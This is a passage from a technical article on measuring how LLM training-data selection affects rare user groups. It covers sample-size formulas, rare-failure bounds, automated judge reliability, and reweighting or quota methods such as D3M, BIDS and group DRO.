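Breaking the results down by group isn't enough if the test is a random sample. Of 1,000 random prompts, only about ten would come from a 1% group. At 80% accuracy, the standard error for that group is

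√(0.8 × 0.2 / 10) ≈ 0.13

or 13 points. Even a fall from 80% to 40% would be only about twice the standard error of the difference between two models.

The usual error bars are also unreliable in small samples. If the model gets eight of ten prompts right, the standard 95% interval runs from 55% to an impossible 105%. If it gets all ten right, the interval is a single point at 100%, even though a model with 80% accuracy would get all ten right about one time in nine. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, an older formula for proportions. The Wilson interval is 49% to 94% for eight out of ten and 72% to 100% for ten out of ten.

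To plan a better test, a developer can use a formula from Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ²

Here n is the number of prompts, δ is the size of the fall we want to detect, and V is the variance of the difference between the two models' scores on a prompt. The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of size δ. If each model answers its own set of prompts, V = 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.37 for a fall from 80% to 70%, so each model needs about 290 prompts.

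Giving both models the same prompts roughly halves that number, because some prompts are hard for both models and don't help measure the difference between them. For example, the second model might fail on 15% of prompts that the first got right and succeed on 5% that the first got wrong. Then V = 0.15 + 0.05 − 0.10² = 0.19, and about 150 prompts are enough. The table assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' results in the paired test.

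| Fall in the group's accuracy | Prompts per model, unpaired | Prompts, paired | Random prompts needed to find the unpaired number in a 1% group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% to 60% | 80 | 40 | 8,000 |
| 80% to 70% | 290 | 150 | 29,000 |
| 80% to 75% | 1,090 | 550 | 109,000 |

Collecting prompts directly from the group takes much less work than finding them in a random sample. Adding paraphrases to a small set helps less than adding new prompts, since a model that fails on one version will often fail on the others. If 290 prompts are ten versions each of 29 questions, and results within a question have a correlation of 0.1, they provide only about as much information as 150 independent prompts.

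Asking for several answers to each prompt also helps. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that for about 7.5% of prompts, a single answer misrepresented whether a model usually refused. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) compared failure rates from 3 and 100 answers per prompt within narrow categories of risk, and found that estimates stabilized after about 20 to 50 answers. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 prompts, taking ten answers instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. But extra answers can't show how the model handles requests that the test leaves out.

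Testing many groups creates false alarms. With 40 languages and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, about two will appear to have changed even if selection affected none of them. Dividing the 5% by 40 solves this, but raises the number of prompts needed per language from 290 to about 610.

Another solution is to explore first and then confirm on new prompts. Kaplan (2026) did this in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* when testing how fine-tuning on harmful advice changed a model's other behaviour. In a preliminary run over seven kinds of behaviour, the overall score didn't change, but two of the seven changed clearly. Kaplan then wrote new questions for those two and reported only the new results.

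### Ruling out rare failures

Some failures matter even if they happen once in a thousand requests. If the true failure rate is 0.1%, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is 0.999ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 2,995. So a developer needs about 3,000 tests without a failure to rule out a rate above 0.1% with 95% confidence. More generally, n tests without a failure rule out rates above roughly 3/n at the same confidence level.

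*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compared eight widely used test suites with this standard, and the largest had 2,100 items. A model that fails on 0.1% of prompts would complete a 520-prompt test without a failure 59% of the time. The uncertainty is far greater for a single rare harm. If a safety test has six prompts about it and the model handles all six safely, the true failure rate could still be as high as 39%.

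Even 3,000 tests without a failure put an upper limit on the failure rate only for prompts like those tested. Kaur compared the prompts in two common safety benchmarks with 9,089 real requests to chatbots. By two measures of similarity, the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real requests. The benchmark prompts may be closer to real attacks, but there is no large public collection of real attacks to check them against.

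### Forecasting from smaller samples

A developer can learn more from each prompt by estimating how *likely* it is to produce a bad response. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used such estimates to predict failures in deployments much larger than the test. They call the chance that a prompt produces the behaviour its elicitation probability, p, and transform it into a score:

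ψ = −log(−log p)

Among the riskiest prompts, this score tends to rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. The method fits a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extends it.

For example, in a test of 1,000 prompts, the riskiest might have a one in 10,000 chance (10⁻⁴) of producing the behaviour and the tenth riskiest a one in a million chance (10⁻⁶). All 1,000 test responses would probably be safe. Moving from the top 1% of prompts to the top 0.1% multiplies the exponent by two thirds, from −6 to −4. Repeating that step gives 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or about one in 460, for the riskiest of 10,000 prompts, and repeating it again gives about one in 60 for the riskiest of 100,000.

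Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes, 72% were within that range, and about a third were too low.

The forecast is fitted to only ten points, so it depends heavily on which prompts happen to be in the test. Jones and colleagues also checked forecasts only up to a thousand times the size of the test, and they assumed that prompts in deployment come from the same distribution as the test prompts. That assumption matters most for rare groups. If a sample has no Hausa requests, the developer can't use it to forecast risk for Hausa and would need a separate sample and forecast for that language. The method also predicts only how bad the worst cases will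 be, not how well the model serves a group in general.

### Three datasets, one recipe

Evaluation can show that a model serves a group badly, but Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* that evaluation alone can't show where in training a failure began. To attribute the failure to data selection, a developer has to use the same recipe to train on at least three datasets: the full pool, a random subset, and a selected subset of the same size as the random one. The figures below are invented.

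| Training data | Accuracy for the rare group (1% of use) | Accuracy for everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Full pool | 80% | 80% |
| Random tenth | 74% | 79% |
| Selected tenth | 66% | 82% |

The group does 14 points worse with the selected data than with the full pool. The gap between the full pool and the random tenth is 6 points, which is the effect of having less data. The other 8 points are the gap between the random tenth and the selected tenth, which is the effect of the score. Without the random subset, the developer would attribute all 14 points to the score. Average accuracy, meanwhile, is 1.8 points higher with the selected data than with the full pool.

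The starting model needs testing too. If it already scored 66% for this group, selection didn't make the model worse for them, but they missed the improvement that the full pool would have brought.

"Same size" should mean the same number of tokens, because some scoring methods rank long answers higher. The developer should also draw a new random subset for each run, since a single draw could by chance include unusually many or few examples from a small group. Training length is harder to match. One pass through the full pool has ten times as many updates as one pass through a tenth of it, so the first comparison mixes the effects of more data and more training.

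Each dataset also needs several training runs, because testing more prompts reduces the uncertainty about a particular model but not about the next model trained the same way. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the seed. Average accuracy was 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. They estimated that, with that much variation, detecting a 6.3-point difference would take about 11 runs per dataset, and a 3.2-point difference about 40. The same formula gives four or five runs for a 10-point difference. These estimates are rough, because with only three runs the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 2.3 to 27.7 points.

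Kirouane and Petrocheilos also made the three-way comparison, using a score that favoured examples with visible backtracking and checking. Accuracy was 69.5% with all 62,562 reasoning examples, 69.5% with the 15,607 that scored highest, and 69.0% with a random 15,607. Their conclusion that data selection does nothing is too strong, because they trained only one model on each dataset. If results vary with the random seed as much as in their other experiment, the difference between two models has a margin of error of about 12 points. They didn't report this comparison by type of user either.

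Some behaviours varied much less between seeds than others. In all three runs, the model reasoned almost entirely in Greek, and the typical length of its reasoning ranged only from 132 to 152 words, while the share of answers that ignored the requested format ranged from 3% to 41%. A developer therefore has to measure the variation separately for each outcome, and preferably for each group.

Training on two more datasets can narrow down the cause. The first is a random subset with the same number of examples from each group as the selected data. If the rare group does better with this subset, the problem lies in which examples the selector kept rather than how many. The second is the selected data with the rare group's discarded examples put back. If the group's performance recovers, the loss of those examples is the likely cause.

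It also helps to check that the test can detect a loss. Kaplan first compared two samples of answers from the same model, which should show no difference, then fine-tuned models on data with increasing shares of harmful advice. To adapt this to data selection, a developer could randomly delete half of a group's examples, then all of them. If the group's results don't change even after all the examples are deleted, either the test is too weak or the model had already learned enough in pretraining.

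Kaplan's results also suggest testing models both with and without step-by-step reasoning. With reasoning on, one model's answers barely changed until 90% of the advice in its training data was harmful, but with reasoning off, they got steadily worse as the harmful share rose.

### Checking the data before training

Counting the examples a selector removed does not require training a model. The retention rate and enrichment ratio show whether the selector treated a group differently, but absolute counts also matter. A selector that keeps 10% of every group leaves 1,000 examples of a group that had 10,000 but only two of a group that had 20, even though the enrichment ratio is 1 for both.

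Groups can also disappear where two categories overlap. Suppose a pool of 100,000 examples has 1,000 in Hausa and 1,000 about self-harm, with 20 that are both. A selector could keep 100 Hausa examples and 100 about self-harm, so both totals look fair, and still drop all 20 in the overlap, leaving the model with no examples of how to respond to a Hausa speaker at risk of self-harm. Random selection would also drop all 20 about 12% of the time, so their loss isn't strong evidence that the score is at fault.

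With 40 languages and 20 kinds of harm, there are 800 combinations, and most will have few or no examples even before selection. Developers can list the most important combinations in advance and record how many examples each has before and after each filter. For preference data, they should count distinct prompts as well as pairs.

Counting the examples from each group can't detect every change. A selector can keep every group at its usual share and still favour refusals or long answers, according to the audit of behavioural drift in instruction data.

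### Translated tests

Many tests in smaller languages are translations of English ones. For *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024), annotators reviewed 2,850 questions from MMLU, an English general-knowledge test, with 50 from each subject. They judged that 28% required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. Of the questions they linked to a single culture, 86.5% were about Western culture and 1.1% about African cultures.

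A Hausa translation of MMLU can show whether a model understands Hausa, but reveals little about whether it knows Nigerian law or customs. A filter could remove that local knowledge without changing the score. Singh and colleagues recommend reporting the culturally sensitive questions separately, because model rankings shifted more on them than on the rest. Separate reporting makes the bias visible, but someone still has to write questions about the missing cultures.

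The answer format can also make a model look worse than it is. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that all 12 of their fine-tuned models seemed to lose about 3 points of common-sense ability. When they asked the same questions in a stricter format, the models instead gained 1.7 points. The models could still answer correctly, but often didn't give their answers in the form that the scoring program expected.

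### Automated judges

Developers often use another language model to grade open-ended answers. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025) tested five such judges on the same correct answers in up to 20 languages per task, and 25 languages in total. A reliable judge would give the same verdict in every language, but agreement across languages averaged roughly 0.3, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was especially poor for languages with little data.

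That figure probably exaggerates the problem. All the answers were correct, so a good judge should accept nearly every one. But this measure of agreement can be low when nearly all verdicts are the same. One judge accepted 96.9% of answers in a reading test but scored only 0.30 for agreement. In mathematics, though, the judges rejected 15% to 44% of correct answers. Fu and Liu tested models from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

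A judge's reliability also depends on what it is judging. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) tested six judges in six languages. The judges were fairly consistent about refusals of violent requests, but much less so about whether financial and other regulated advice was safe or whether a response was culturally sensitive.

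Checks against people have given better results. In *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), the majority verdict of three judges matched human labels about 94% of the time on average across languages. *IndicSafe* (2026) used one judge to grade 60,000 responses in 12 South Asian languages. Bilingual reviewers then checked 5% of them, sampled from every language and kind of harm, and agreed with the judge at about 0.64 on the chance-corrected scale. Such checks are far from universal. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviewed 33 papers and found that researchers tended to trust these judges too much and often relied on just one.

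An imperfect judge can still be useful for comparing two models. Kaplan argues that its biases cancel out if they are the same for both, unless the change is entirely of a kind the judge can't detect. Random mistakes still make the difference look smaller. Suppose a judge flags 70% of bad responses and 10% of good ones. If selection raises the true failure rate from 20% to 30%, the measured rate rises from 22% to 28%, and detecting the change takes about 810 prompts per model instead of 290 with a perfect judge.

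Data selection can also change the judge's mistakes. Some judges rate longer answers higher, and training on highly rated demonstrations can make a model's answers longer. The judge might then rate the model trained on selected data higher even if its answers are no better, so human reviewers should check a sample of answers from each model in each language.

### Groups without labels

These comparisons work only if the developer can tell which prompts belong to the group. Few datasets record a user's dialect or background, so developers may have to rely on an automatic detector, and even a good one is unreliable for a rare group.

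If 1% of prompts are in a dialect, and a detector finds 80% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the others, only about 45% of the prompts it flags will be in the dialect. A 10-point fall in the model's accuracy for speakers of the dialect would then look like a fall of about 4.5 points, and detecting it would take roughly five times as many prompts. Having speakers check the flagged prompts would remove most of the false matches, but would not recover the dialect prompts that the detector missed.

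If nobody has thought of the group, a developer can sort test prompts into clusters by content and style, then look for clusters where the model trained on selected data does worse than the one trained on randomly chosen data. Some clusters will look bad by chance, so the developer has to confirm the difference with new prompts of the same kind. This method can't reveal harm to people whose requests are missing from the test or whose prompts look like everyone else's.

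## Which selection methods keep coverage, and what do they cost?

A developer who finds that a score harms a small group can switch to a method designed to keep that group covered. The choice of method depends mostly on what the developer knows about the data.

| What the developer knows | What the developer can do | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The group of every training example | Set quotas, repeat examples or weight groups during training | Labelling the pool, and overfitting to repeated examples |
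| The groups in a small test set | Keep or remove training examples by their effect on each group | Computing gradients for the pool |
| No groups | Spread the selection over clusters or dissimilar examples | Missing groups that look like everyone else |
| Which kinds of data are missing | Write, translate or generate new examples | Checking the new data, and possible losses in other abilities |

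### Quotas and temperature sampling

If every example has a group label, a developer can set each group's share of the selected data directly. A quota fixes the share by hand. Temperature sampling calculates it from the group's share of the pool, p_g:

q_g = p_g^(1/T) / Σ_h p_h^(1/T)

A temperature T of 1 keeps the original shares, and higher temperatures make them more equal. Suppose three languages make up 95%, 4% and 1% of the pool. With T = 2, the formula takes the square root of each share, giving about 0.975, 0.2 and 0.1. Dividing each by their total gives new shares of about 76%, 16% and 8%.

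The mix with the lowest average error follows a formula of the same form, with T = 1 + b, where b measures how quickly a group's error falls as examples are added. If a group's error is inversely proportional to its number of examples (b = 1), a square root is ideal. With b = 0.5, the ideal shares are about 86%, 10% and 4%. But the derivation assumes that every additional example is new.

With a budget of 10,000 and T = 2, the rarest language gets about 780 places. If the pool has only 100 examples in that language, each one appears about eight times, or 24 times over three passes. The model may then memorise those 100 answers without getting better at other requests in the language. The English–Romanian translation model described earlier overfitted in this way. Repetition would also turn five wrong answers among the 100 into about 40.

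Capping the number of copies of each example limits the damage from repetition. With a cap of three, the rarest language gets 300 places, or 3% of the data, and the other languages share the rest. The developer can also set aside some of the rarest language's examples before copying the rest. If the loss on those examples rises while the training loss keeps falling, the model is overfitting.

Quotas set how many examples a group gets but not which ones. Random choice within each group is a good default, since the class quotas in the CIFAR-100 experiment lost their advantage when the images were chosen by GraNd score. The multilingual web filters used a milder form of quota, ranking each language's documents separately.

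Bukkapatnam, Karuturi and colleagues, in *FairCore*, which appears on the website of the machine-learning conference ICML, study quotas more formally. They consider a coreset, a small weighted subset that stands in for the whole dataset. If a developer chooses m examples only to approximate the dataset as a whole, they prove that group j's excess error is at least of the order of

σ_j² ρ_j / m, with ρ_j = n / n_j

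where n is the size of the dataset, n_j is the size of the group and σ_j² is a variance for the group. For a group with half of the data, ρ_j is 2, and for a group with 1% it is 100. With equal variances, the smaller group's minimum excess error is therefore 50 times as large.

This bound alone doesn't show that selecting by score hurts small groups more than random selection does. Random selection would keep m/ρ_j examples from the group on average, so a random subset should lose accuracy at about the same rate.

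FairCore builds a coreset that is accurate for every group as well as overall. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the coreset's size grows as kd/δ², where k is the number of groups, d measures the complexity of the model and δ is the error allowed for each group. Halving the allowed error therefore quadruples the size. Sampling about d/δ² examples from each group, whatever its share of the data, would require a similar total.

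FairCore kept 10% of the data and raised worst-group accuracy by up to 14.2 percentage points over random selection, and by up to 6.5 points over the best competing method, on tests in Indigenous American, African and Indian languages. Average accuracy showed no statistically significant drop, but each comparison used only five seeds, so a drop would have to exceed about 1.2 times the standard deviation of the differences between runs to count as significant. The tests cover tasks such as finding names in text, so they are weak evidence of how a chatbot would behave.

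Gaps between groups may depend on more than group size. *Fair Dataset Distillation via Cross-Group Barycenter Alignment*, which studies compressing datasets into a few synthetic examples, finds that these gaps also depend on where each group lies in the model's internal representation.

### Weighting groups in preference training

Group labels also make it possible to keep every preference pair and change the weights during training. The group robust method from Ramesh and colleagues applies group DRO to preference pairs. Pairs from small groups come up less often, so the method multiplies their losses by N/N_g, the size of the dataset divided by the size of the group. (They call the method GRPO, but it is unrelated to group relative policy optimisation, which has the same abbreviation.)

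In simulations where two groups had the same number of examples but different preferences, weights based on group size were equal and so changed nothing. The adaptive weights still reduced the worst group's loss.

The test on real opinions used a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and survey data from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with 309 to 712 examples per country. Most of the extra weight went to the two countries the model had performed worst for before preference training. If the paper numbers the countries in the order it lists them, these were Egypt and Japan, and Japan had the most data. A group's size can therefore be a poor guide to how much help it needs.

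Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that the method can lower average performance and offers little advantage when groups are equally large and equally difficult. They also treated each country's most popular answer as the preferred one, so the training data left out minority opinions within a country.

Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, try to sacrifice less average performance. Their method weights each group in proportion to exp((1 − h_g)/0.1), where h_g is the group's past reward on a scale from 0 to 1. If two groups have past rewards of 0.8 and 0.7, their weights are 27% and 73%. The better-served group keeps some influence, whereas a method that trains only on the worst-served group at each step would give it no weight.

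In tests on opinion surveys with three small models, APPA improved results for the worst-served group by up to 28% compared with a plain average of the groups' rewards. It usually also had a higher overall average than training on the worst group alone. The main exception was the smallest model on groups within the United States, where training on the worst group averaged 0.823 and APPA averaged 0.780. All the tests used multiple-choice questions and treated another model's predictions of each group's answers as correct.

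*Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) keeps the weights unchanged and instead compares each response's reward with the rewards typical of its own preference group. A response that is good by a small group's standards then gets a positive advantage even if the majority's rewards are usually higher.

### When only the test set has labels

Labelling a few hundred test prompts is much easier than labelling a whole pool. BIDS, the selector from Dai and colleagues, needs only target examples that represent each task. Differences in the scale of influence scores made LESS favour some tasks, so BIDS rescales the scores before picking examples one at a time.

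The length of the target answers explains part of those differences. For six of the seven tests, tasks with shorter answers had higher average influence, with a correlation of −0.77. MMLU had the shortest answers and the highest influence. A group whose target answers are short could therefore get more than its fair share of the data for reasons unrelated to usefulness. The correlation across individual target examples was only −0.08, so length isn't the whole explanation.

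An ablation shows how much each of BIDS's two changes contributed at a 10% budget.

| Selector | Average over seven tests |
|---|---|
| Random baseline | 44.9 |
| LESS, highest average influence on any task | 44.4 |
| Highest influence on any single target example | 45.0 |
| The same, with rescaled scores | 45.6 |
| BIDS, with rescaled scores and step-by-step choice | 46.0 |

About two thirds of BIDS's lead over random selection came from one test of following precise instructions, where the score rose from 17.8 to 23.4. At a 15% budget, the lead shrank to 0.4 points, and BIDS scored 1.5 points lower than random selection on logic.

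Training for four passes on the 15% of the data that BIDS selected gave an average score of 47.1, compared with 46.9 for one pass over all the data. The model trained on all the data still scored higher on some tasks, including HumanEval (52.6 against 50.0).

Researchers can also use test-set labels to decide which training examples to remove. In *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024) look for the training examples that cause a classifier to fail on small groups.

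1. Estimate how much each training example i raises or lowers the model's score for the correct answer on every validation example.
2. Average these effects within each group g to get τ(g)ᵢ.
3. Combine the groups' averages, with more weight on groups that have a higher loss ℓ_g.
4. Remove the examples with a negative total and retrain.

The total in the third step is

Aᵢ = Σ_g exp(ℓ_g) τ(g)ᵢ / Σ_g exp(ℓ_g)

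Suppose a small group has a loss of 1.5 and a large one has a loss of 0.2, which gives them weights of 0.79 and 0.21. A training example that lowers the small group's score by 0.3 and raises the large group's by 0.6 has a weighted total of about −0.11. D3M removes this example, but a selector based on the average effect would keep it.

The table shows worst-group accuracy on three image tasks and one text task, MultiNLI.

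| Method | Group labels used | CelebA, age | CelebA, hair | Waterbirds | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on everything | None | 56.7% | 45.9% | 57.9% | 67.2% |
| D3M | Validation set | 75.6% | 90.0% | 87.2% | 76.0% |
| Subsampling to equal groups | Training and validation sets | 68.5% | 88.3% | 85.5% | 67.8% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation sets | 74.8% | 90.6% | 72.5% | 77.7% |
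| Automatic D3M | None | 76.0% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 75.0% |

The D3M results are good evidence that pruning can help small groups if the score measures what those groups need. On the CelebA age task, D3M had to remove only about 10,000 of the 50,000 training images, while balancing the groups would have removed 30,000. Many of the worst-scoring images had wrong labels, such as platinum blond hair labelled as grey, so part of the benefit came from removing labelling errors.

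Jain and colleagues don't report average accuracy in their main comparison, but in a separate ImageNet test, D3M improved accuracy on the worst-performing groups without significantly changing overall accuracy. The first step takes a lot of computation because they typically average the estimates over 100 models. A developer could try the same weighting with the gradients that LESS uses, which need less computation, but nobody has yet shown that this protects rare users of a chatbot.

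### Working without any labels

Jain and colleagues point out that protecting completely unknown groups is impossible in theory, because anyone can define a group made up only of a model's mistakes, where accuracy is zero. A method therefore has to assume something about what groups look like.

Automatic D3M assumes that the model relies on different training examples for a neglected group than for everyone else. It splits the validation examples into two groups along the main direction in which this reliance varies. This worked well on the four tasks, although for MultiNLI the researchers chose the direction by hand after inspecting the candidates.

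Other methods assume that different groups have different embeddings. Dong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning the Query Space*, start with any quality score and, after choosing each example, lower every other candidate's score in proportion to its similarity to the chosen one. Suppose two recipe requests each score 0.9 and have a similarity of 0.95, while an unusual request scores 0.5 and has a similarity of 0.1 to the recipes. Choosing one recipe lowers the other's score to 0.9 − 0.95 × 0.9 ≈ 0.05 and the unusual request's score to 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.41, so the unusual request is chosen next.

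Models trained this way on 1–2% of the Alpaca demonstrations beat models trained on the full set in seven of nine comparisons. Those results are averages over users. How well the method protects a particular group depends on the embedding. If a request in dialect has nearly the same embedding as its standard English version, choosing the standard version removes most of the dialect request's score.

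Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, sorted emotion-labelled texts into six clusters by their embeddings and used different mixes of them for training and testing. Giving more weight to the highest-loss clusters barely helped. Worst-group accuracy rose from 76.2% to 76.8% for a small Qwen model and stayed at 83.4% for a small Llama model.

The full method reached 81.7% on Qwen by also training on slightly altered prompt embeddings and allowing for wrong preference labels. Altering the embeddings alone gave 80.4%, so the group weights probably contributed little, possibly because the clusters captured topic instead of which response people preferred. Balancing topics also had a limited effect on answer length in the constrained-selector experiment.

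*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) estimates how common each view is directly from preference comparisons, without using clusters, and then aims to represent views in proportion. But many different populations could produce the same comparisons. If 10% of votes favour a gentle reply, a tenth of people may always want one, or everyone may want one a tenth of the time.

### Adding data with templates

When a group has few or no examples, the alternative to selection is to create new ones. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) generated safety data in many languages. Because the translating model may refuse harmful prompts, they made each prompt harmless before translating it.

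1. A language model replaces the harmful words in an English prompt with labelled blanks, such as one for an illegal substance.
2. The model translates the harmless template and writes two paraphrases of it.
3. The model fills the blanks with harmful terms, harmless terms or local references, such as an extremist group from the region.
4. A second model checks that the result is fluent and has the intended meaning.

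They expanded 2,500 English prompts into about 1.8 million prompts in 44 languages, and set aside everything derived from 500 of the originals for testing. A second test set covers 60 languages. The harmless versions teach the model that a request can resemble a harmful one and still be safe.

The tests revealed failures that an English-only test would miss. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 complied with none of 200 harmful requests in English but with 13.7% of the translated versions. However, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model complied more often in English (13.0%) than in translation (5.3%). With the rest of the wording fixed, local references caused failures about as often as generic terms did, but fewer than half of the behaviours that failed with either failed with both.

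Neuwinger and colleagues next fine-tuned four smaller models on refusals and harmless answers, then gave them preference training. The table shows how each model scored on the 60-language test and a school mathematics test, both as its developer released it and after this training.

| Model | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3% → 1.4% | 10.3% → 6.3% | 63.3% → 51.4% |
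| Apertus 1.5 8B | 2.3% → 1.3% | 23.2% → 6.0% | 80.2% → 72.4% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5% → 2.9% | 2.7% → 19.8% | 83.0% → 76.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9% → 2.0% | 4.5% → 5.3% | 84.0% → 68.5% |

All four models became safer, and the researchers report nearly equal gains in languages absent from the training data. Mathematics scores fell by 7 to 16 points, which the researchers think may partly reflect the quality of the general instructions they mixed in. Olmo also refused many more harmless requests. That increase may be overstated, because human reviewers agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked, compared with 91% of the "harmful" ones.

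Templates add languages more easily than kinds of harm. Every training prompt is derived from one of 2,000 English originals, so a kind of harm missing from those originals will mostly be missing in all 44 languages. The main experiments don't compare the new data with a carefully selected subset of existing data, so they can't show which is the better use of a budget.

### Overlaps, privacy and noisy labels

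People belong to several groups at once, which complicates quotas and weights. If a developer repeats Hausa examples eight times and self-harm examples eight times, a Hausa example about self-harm could appear 64 times if the two factors are multiplied. Using only the larger factor or capping the repeats avoids this. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) proves that a single model can give each of several overlapping groups results comparable to those from the best fixed random mix of responses for that group. The guarantee covers only groups that the developer names in advance.

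Labels can also put people's privacy at risk, because recording the dialect, religion or disability of everyone who contributes to a dataset creates a sensitive record that someone could leak or misuse. D3M and BIDS reduce this risk because volunteers could supply the labelled test examples. With APPA, each group's preference data stay on its own system and the developer receives only rewards, though in a group of three or four people the rewards could still reveal individual opinions.

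Wrong labels are most harmful in methods that give more weight to groups with a high loss. If a fifth of a small group's preference labels are wrong, its loss will stay high and its weight may keep growing. Jian and Yang limit the effect of wrong labels by assuming that up to a fraction ρ of them could be reversed. The loss on a pair is then lowest when the reward gap is

log[(1 − ρ) / ρ]

or about 2.9 if ρ is 5%. Ordinary preference training always rewards a larger gap. Since group weights fade as the gaps grow, a finite target might also help them last, though Jian and Yang didn't test this.

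Their theoretical guarantee still depends on the size of the smallest group. The guaranteed error shrinks with roughly the fourth root of that size, so halving the error would take 16 times as many examples from that group.

### When random selection is safer

Random selection keeps every group near its original share on average, including groups nobody has named. It takes little compute, and the loss in average performance can be modest. At a 10% budget, it beat LESS and scored 1.1 points below BIDS. In another experiment, it scored 3.7 points below a quality selector.

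No method has proved reliable enough to use without testing. Barham (2026), in *The Effect of Coresets on Demographic Bias in Encoder-Only Transformer Models*, compared several ways of selecting training data for text classifiers. Selection changed the gaps between demographic groups, but the size and direction of the change varied between datasets, and no method was best on all of them.

A cautious developer could therefore start from random selection and require evidence before replacing it:

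1. Keep every example from any known group with fewer than about 3/f examples, where f is the fraction of the pool to keep. At a 10% budget, this protects groups with fewer than 30 examples, which random selection could easily remove entirely.
2. Choose the rest at random, within each group if labels exist, and train several models on the result.
3. Switch to a score only if it raises average performance by more than the normal variation between runs, and if the tests rule out a serious loss for every known group.
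4. If a group has too few test prompts to rule out such a loss, exempt its examples from the score. If the developer can't identify those examples in the pool, random selection is safer for the whole dataset.

The exception is a pool with many wrong or dangerous examples, because random selection keeps those in proportion too. The developer can first filter out the clearest errors, have speakers or specialists check a sample of what was removed from each small group, and then select at random from what remains.
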